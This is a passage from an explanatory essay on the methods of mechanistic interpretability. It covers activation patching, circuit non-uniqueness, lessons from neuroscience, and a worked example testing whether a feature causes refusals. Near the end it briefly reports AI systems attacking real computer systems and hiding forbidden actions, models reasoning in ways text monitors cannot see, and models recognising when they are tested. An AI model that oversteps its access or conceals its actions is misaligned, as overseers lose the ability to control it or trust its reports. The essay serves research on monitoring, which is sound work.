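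The result also depends on what replaces the neuron's original activity. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 when a prompt is about France and 9 when it is about Italy. Setting it to zero removes everything the neuron does for both prompts, while replacing 10 with 9 removes only the difference between them. The first intervention might ruin the answer while the second leaves it unchanged, because the first tests whether the answer depends on the neuron's activity at all and the second tests whether it depends on that difference. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which these two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons.

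Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had warned in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the choice of replacement and the measure of success can change which parts of a network appear important. The GPT-2 patch shows why the measure matters. On average, the model's scores for the two names differed by 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of "Mary". The patch reduced this difference by 47 per cent, to about 1.9, or odds of roughly 6 to 1. At those odds the model is much less certain but still answers "Mary". Makelov's team called the effect substantial because several components that each had such an effect could together reverse the answer, while Wu's team called the same patch a failure because the answer hardly ever changed.

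### Where a fact is and where an edit works

To support a claim about where a model stores a fact, researchers often edited that place and checked that the model's answer changed. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to locate facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, then changed them with small edits to the weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits could work just as well in layers where patching had not located the fact, so the strength of the patching result was a poor guide to where to edit.

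A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm where a fact is stored. Hase's team pointed out that an edit on its own does not show whether success increases with the strength of the evidence for that location, whether the location is necessary, or whether another would work better. Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation for the mismatch. They showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit Meng's team had used, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant path that overrides the stored fact without changing it.

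The same caution applies to repairing a model's mistakes. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs of names and tasks, then a block of random text, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. When the models answered wrongly, probes still found the right task about 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. When the researchers changed only the name in the question, the probes' output changed with it, so the probes were not just detecting which tasks the text mentioned.

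In a related version of the task, the researchers shifted the activations towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by between 4 and 43 percentage points and by 17 on average. Random shifts of the same size corrected fewer errors. In the model that gained least, even shifting the activations towards the known right answer corrected only 18 per cent of mistakes, so the probe's quality was not the only limit.

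This is evidence that some binding errors occur because the model fails to use information it has. It does not show how models normally retrieve a correct binding, because the intervention might strengthen the usual mechanism or bypass it. Ravulapalli and colleagues acknowledged that they had not worked out the later computation.

### Several explanations for the same evidence

Even the results of a perfect intervention may fit more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues gave a small example in their paper on dead salmon. Two units, A and B, both copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the network's behaviour exactly. Preferring the smaller circuit does not decide between them, because they are the same size.

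Setting the units one at a time does distinguish the possible circuits. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the real network outputs 1. The circuit containing only A would output 0, because it leaves B out. Setting A to 1 rules out the other small circuit in the same way, so only the circuit with both units remains. Real networks have far too many components to test every combination. For example, there are about 10⁶² ways to choose 38 attention heads from 672. Oh and Demberg's comparison with ten random sets shows that their 38 heads are special, but it doesn't rule out another set that would do as well.

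An earlier paper by Méloux's group, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), measured how common the problem is in networks small enough to check completely. The group trained these networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed the usual causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

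To test whether a network follows some algorithm, researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then check whether changing an activation has the same effect as changing the matching variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as necessary. A sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm itself, so researchers learn nothing about the network from a match.

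Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, but that assumes networks store information linearly. The binding ID claim is less vulnerable to this problem than many others because Feng and Steinhardt found their tags by simple averaging rather than by searching for a map that would make the theory fit. Their account still assumes that the model adds a tag to each word, and the multiple-choice task showed that models don't always do so.

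Researchers soon asked whether these problems affect larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with few connections in common can reproduce the same behaviour. Large networks have so many possible circuits that some will produce nearly the same final activations, and small differences in those activations do not change the model's answer if it scores far enough above the alternatives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found multiple valid circuits in real language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

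It is less clear how much this matters. If two circuits carry out the same computation with different parts, a researcher who finds either one could describe the computation correctly, and the title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reflects that reading. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits obtained through different defensible choices of method and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. In that case, the choice of method changes the explanation as well as the list of parts.

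*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examined the problem in language models from three families. The researchers tested every subset of groups of neurons like those an interpretability study would report. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Explanations are therefore least secure for uncertain answers, which are often the ones people most need to understand.

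## Standards for mechanistic claims, and the limits of the comparison

The results of one experiment on a neural network can fit several explanations of the same behaviour, so researchers need standards for how much to conclude from them. Several groups have borrowed such standards from neuroscience, which has faced similar problems for decades.

### From measurement to organisation

Hu and colleagues propose a series of questions for anyone trying to explain how a brain or a network produces a behaviour. They start with measurement, because different methods can give different pictures of the same system. The next question is what kind of part to study, such as single neurons, features, circuits or patterns across a whole population. Hu and colleagues would treat the idea that the behaviour is organised at a particular level as a hypothesis, though people tend to assume it once that level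 gives them a promising result. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, experimenters could still read details of a task from the population's activity after excluding the neurons that were individually selective, which a search for selective neurons would have missed.

The remaining questions are whether the system uses the information, what each part does with it, and how the parts depend on one another. Experimenters damaged, silenced or stimulated brain areas and confirmed that face-selective neurons help produce the perception of faces. They did not learn from this what the neurons compute or how later areas use the result.

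Intervening on a part can change behaviour without making the part's role clear, as with the zebra finches, so Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where and when an intervention should have its effect.

Their example of organisation comes from a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues on how mice plan movements. While a mouse waits to move, neural activity in a motor area on both sides of its brain predicts the coming movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, both sides might hold a copy, or each might depend on the other. When Li's team briefly silenced one side, the activity was disturbed but quickly returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from.

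Hu and colleagues also ask what stays the same when conditions change. Separately trained sparse autoencoders often learn different individual features, but these features can still span the same region of activation space. In that case, the region may be a better unit to study than any one feature.

This is sensible advice, and the examples show mistakes it could have prevented. But Hu and colleagues chose those examples with hindsight, and they did not test whether researchers who follow the principles reach more reliable conclusions.

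### Severe tests

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) ask how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. They borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a false claim would probably fail.

Suppose a method reports a mechanism in 95 per cent of the networks that have it, and a researcher initially thinks the mechanism is as likely to be present as absent. If the method also reports it in 60 per cent of networks that lack it, the probability that a positive result is right is

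0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

If the method makes this mistake in only 5 per cent of such networks, the probability rises to 0.95. Researchers therefore need to know how the method behaves when the mechanism is missing, which they cannot learn from successful examples alone. Vilas and colleagues recommend checking that a claim's predictions differ from what an untrained network would show and from what any plausible rival mechanism would produce.

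They do not apply this standard to gamma, but it can be extended to the grouping experiments. Comparing one long bar with two short ones was a weak test, because synchrony could have increased even if the brain never used it to group anything. The curve-tracing experiment was a more severe test, because the hypothesis could pass only if synchrony followed the monkeys' grouping, and synchrony did not follow it.

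Vilas and colleagues also warn against treating the location of a mechanism as an explanation. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood the circuits' functions better only after proposing what steps the processing requires. Similarly, a researcher who finds the layer that affects a model's recall of a fact still has to explain what the layer does.

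### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Neuroscience methods are hard to check on brains because nobody knows the right answers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand its design completely, from single transistors to the modules that store numbers and do arithmetic.

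The researchers used an exact simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours, and recorded the chip as each game started up. Then they analysed the chip as neuroscientists would analyse a brain.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording began by removing transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor running three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so a naive researcher might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong, for example. These transistors actually carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need during start-up.

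Treating each switch from off to on as a spike gave similarly misleading results. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them directly controlled brightness. Another analysis tried to infer which modules influence which by testing whether activity in one predicts later activity in another. It found some real connections, but missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall. (Both are places where the chip stores numbers.)

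Jonas and Kording also averaged activity within regions of the chip to imitate local field potentials. They found rhythms that differed between regions, much as they do in brains. The particular frequencies were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip. But another of their analyses detected the chip's clock, a regular signal that times its operations. A rhythm can therefore be essential or incidental even within the same device, and researchers cannot determine which just by detecting it. Jonas and Kording noted that neuroscientists face this question about synchrony.

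An older thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, makes a similar point about damage. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. Those with faulty video all have damaged video cards. She concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how the card works.

The chip study was not entirely fair to neuroscience. The simulated games received no input from a player, and the researchers studied only their start-up. Jonas and Kording accepted that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one calculation. Brains also differ greatly from chips, and Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that we do not know whether the brain has a similar hierarchy of modules. The study is good evidence that more data alone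 would not make these methods work, but it does not show that they fail on brains.

### Testing methods on known answers

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers now do this, for example, using the artificial data with 3,200 known directions and the small networks for which Méloux's group could list every explanation.

Another approach is to give a language model a hidden fault and see whether investigators can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method of translating activations into sentences this way, by having AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the translations did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

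This is stronger evidence than a collection of plausible translations, because the agents could have given the wrong answer. But a planted fault may be simpler than one that develops during ordinary training, so finding it does not show how well a method works on unplanned faults. A method that cannot find the planted fault probably should not be trusted to find unplanned ones either.

### Example: "feature F makes the model refuse"

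Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature, F, that is active for 90 per cent of the requests a chatbot refuses and 5 per cent of those it answers. A researcher claims that F makes the chatbot refuse.

The researcher first has to say what counts as a refusal. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) found that interpretability research had concentrated on the parts of networks and paid less attention to defining the behaviour. In its example, a study of deception would begin by asking what it means for an AI system to lie. For refusal, the researcher must decide whether to include partial answers, changes of subject and cases where the model lacks the tools to carry out a request.

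| Question | Evidence needed | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is the measurement sound? | F predicts refusals of new requests, as judged by people | Features from a randomised network predict them equally well |
| Is F the right part to study? | F explains refusals at least as well as single neurons or larger groups do | Something that merely overlaps with F accounts for its whole effect |
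| Does the model use F? | Reducing F makes refusals rarer, and raising it within its normal range makes them more common | Neither change does more than a matched random direction, even with backup parts disabled |
| Is F's role to trigger refusal? | Changing F changes the decision but not the model's assessment of the request | Reducing F makes the model stop recognising harmful requests |
| How does F fit into the process? | Signs of harm activate F, and later parts turn its activity into a refusal | Blocking F's effect on those later parts leaves refusals unchanged |
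| How general is the claim? | The result holds for other topics, languages and phrasings | F matters only for the wording used in the original tests |

Measurement can go wrong even in a simple experiment. Suppose that removing F reduces the model's refusals of 100 harmful requests from 95 to 20. A program that counts every response without "I can't" or "I'm sorry" as an answer will report 75 new answers. But if 60 of those responses are gibberish, the intervention mostly broke the model, and only 15 refusals turned into real answers.

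F's role is harder to establish. F might represent the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse, or the apologetic wording that usually follows. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for the property it represents. A researcher who finds F has identified something inside the network, but the claim about refusal also depends on what F represents.

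In most refusals, all three possible meanings of F occur together, so the researcher needs unusual cases that separate them.

| Request and response | If F represents harm | If F represents the decision to refuse | If F represents apologetic wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered without apology | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Harmful, refused bluntly | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Harmless, refused bluntly | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
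| Harmless, answered with an apology | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

If F appears to represent the decision to refuse, the researcher can reduce it and ask the model whether the request is dangerous. If F does have that role, the model should now answer the request but still describe it as dangerous. If the model instead calls the request safe, F probably contributes to recognising harm. Reducing F would still affect refusals in that case, but the original claim would have been wrong about its role.

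The comparison with gamma is an inference, since none of these papers makes it. In the early recordings of synchrony, stimuli that people would group differently also differed in other ways, much as harm, refusal and apology usually occur together here. In both cases, researchers need examples that separate the proposed explanation from what usually accompanies it.

The organisation may also be more complicated than the claim suggests. Suppose the model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests normally, 90 without F, 92 without another feature, G, and only 15 without both. Removing either feature alone has little effect, probably because the other can largely replace it. The mouse's motor area is arranged similarly. A researcher who tested only F would have missed this redundancy.

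### What complete access solves

Interpretability researchers can record every activation and rerun the same input, so they avoid some of the worst practical problems in the gamma debate, such as muscle signals, missed neurons and changes in an animal's alertness or eye movements.

Researchers can also change a single activation in a neural network and leave the rest of that layer exactly as it was. Engel and colleagues had thought this kind of isolated change was out of reach in vertebrate brains. Later layers will respond to the change, but researchers can record those responses too.

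Complete access to a system is not enough to explain it. Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip but learned little from their methods about how it works. Biologists have a complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

Access also doesn't settle how to divide a network into parts. Suppose F is the combined activity of 40 neurons. A description in terms of F and one in terms of the individual neurons could predict the same results for every experiment that changes the neurons together. The description using F is more convenient for controlling refusals, while the one using individual neurons may be better for finding out how training produced those refusals.

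Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network, and that researchers should judge a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This seems right for choices like the one between F and its neurons, but a description can still be false. For example, if changing only 20 of the 40 neurons removes the whole effect, it is false that all 40 contribute equally.

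A language model also differs from a brain in having no spikes, so nothing in it corresponds exactly to two neurons firing within a few milliseconds of each other. Researchers can use the gamma debate to help judge evidence about a network, but not to predict what mechanism they will find. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a network is only a hypothesis about the outside world until independent evidence supports it. The discovery of binding IDs in language models is therefore not evidence that the brain uses similar tags.

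Networks also change much faster than brains. Cammarata found with the retrained image classifier that a better architecture can make neurons much easier to interpret. A correct conclusion about one generation of networks may therefore not apply to the next.

### The cost of giving up too early

Strict standards can lead researchers to abandon an idea that is partly right. Critics called the synchrony hypothesis untenable in 1999, but if everyone had then stopped studying gamma timing, nobody would have found the later evidence that it affects how one visual area responds to another. In another example, Vilas and colleagues report that neuroscientists made progress in explaining how the brain divides speech into segments by studying the oscillations of groups of neurons instead of the detailed connections between them.

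Something similar may have happened with individual neurons in artificial networks. Cammarata blames architectural problems and weak tools for much of the apparent confusion that drove researchers away from neurons. If so, researchers mistook a problem with particular networks and methods for a general fact about neural networks. But they could make the opposite mistake by returning to neurons too readily.

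Rejecting a claim doesn't require abandoning the work behind it. If F turns out to represent harm and not the decision to refuse, the original claim is wrong, but F could still be useful for detecting harmful requests. Vilas and colleagues likewise defend incomplete explanations, which they call mechanistic sketches, as long as researchers go on to fill in the gaps.

### When a research programme should change course

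Research teams also have to decide when to give up on a goal. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing focus on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them down into understandable components and working out how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think.

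One reason was that the company needed to investigate cases in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text alone. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text looks more promising. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

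Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, following its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team gave up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and it now measures progress on practical test tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that someone is testing it, where simply adding a chosen direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

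Cammarata is much more optimistic about fully explaining networks. If individual neurons are mostly understandable, researchers can study a network's own parts and use large numbers of AI agents to test explanations of them. This would remove one of the main obstacles, but researchers would still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together.

The decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are only weak evidence that a full explanation is impossible. A team that expects dangerous behaviour within months has good reason to work on monitoring even if it thinks a full explanation is achievable in ten years.

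The two goals also require different evidence. A monitor can use F to detect harmful requests without anyone knowing exactly what F does, if the monitor works reliably on new cases. Even this reliability is hard to achieve when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. For every 10,000 conversations, it will produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, slightly less than one true alarm. An explanation of F's role could help the team predict when further training will make the monitor less reliable.

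On practical tasks, researchers can tell when a method is failing by comparing it with a simpler one. But such tasks favour methods that produce results quickly, and could make a slow but promising programme look like a failure. Researchers who want full explanations could set a different kind of target in advance, such as using an explanation to predict a model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Tang's team did this on a small scale when it predicted that language models would lose track of objects in boxes. If such explanations start to cover more complicated behaviour, researchers have a good case for continuing. If they keep missing their targets and respond by loosening their definition of an explanation, they should probably try something else.
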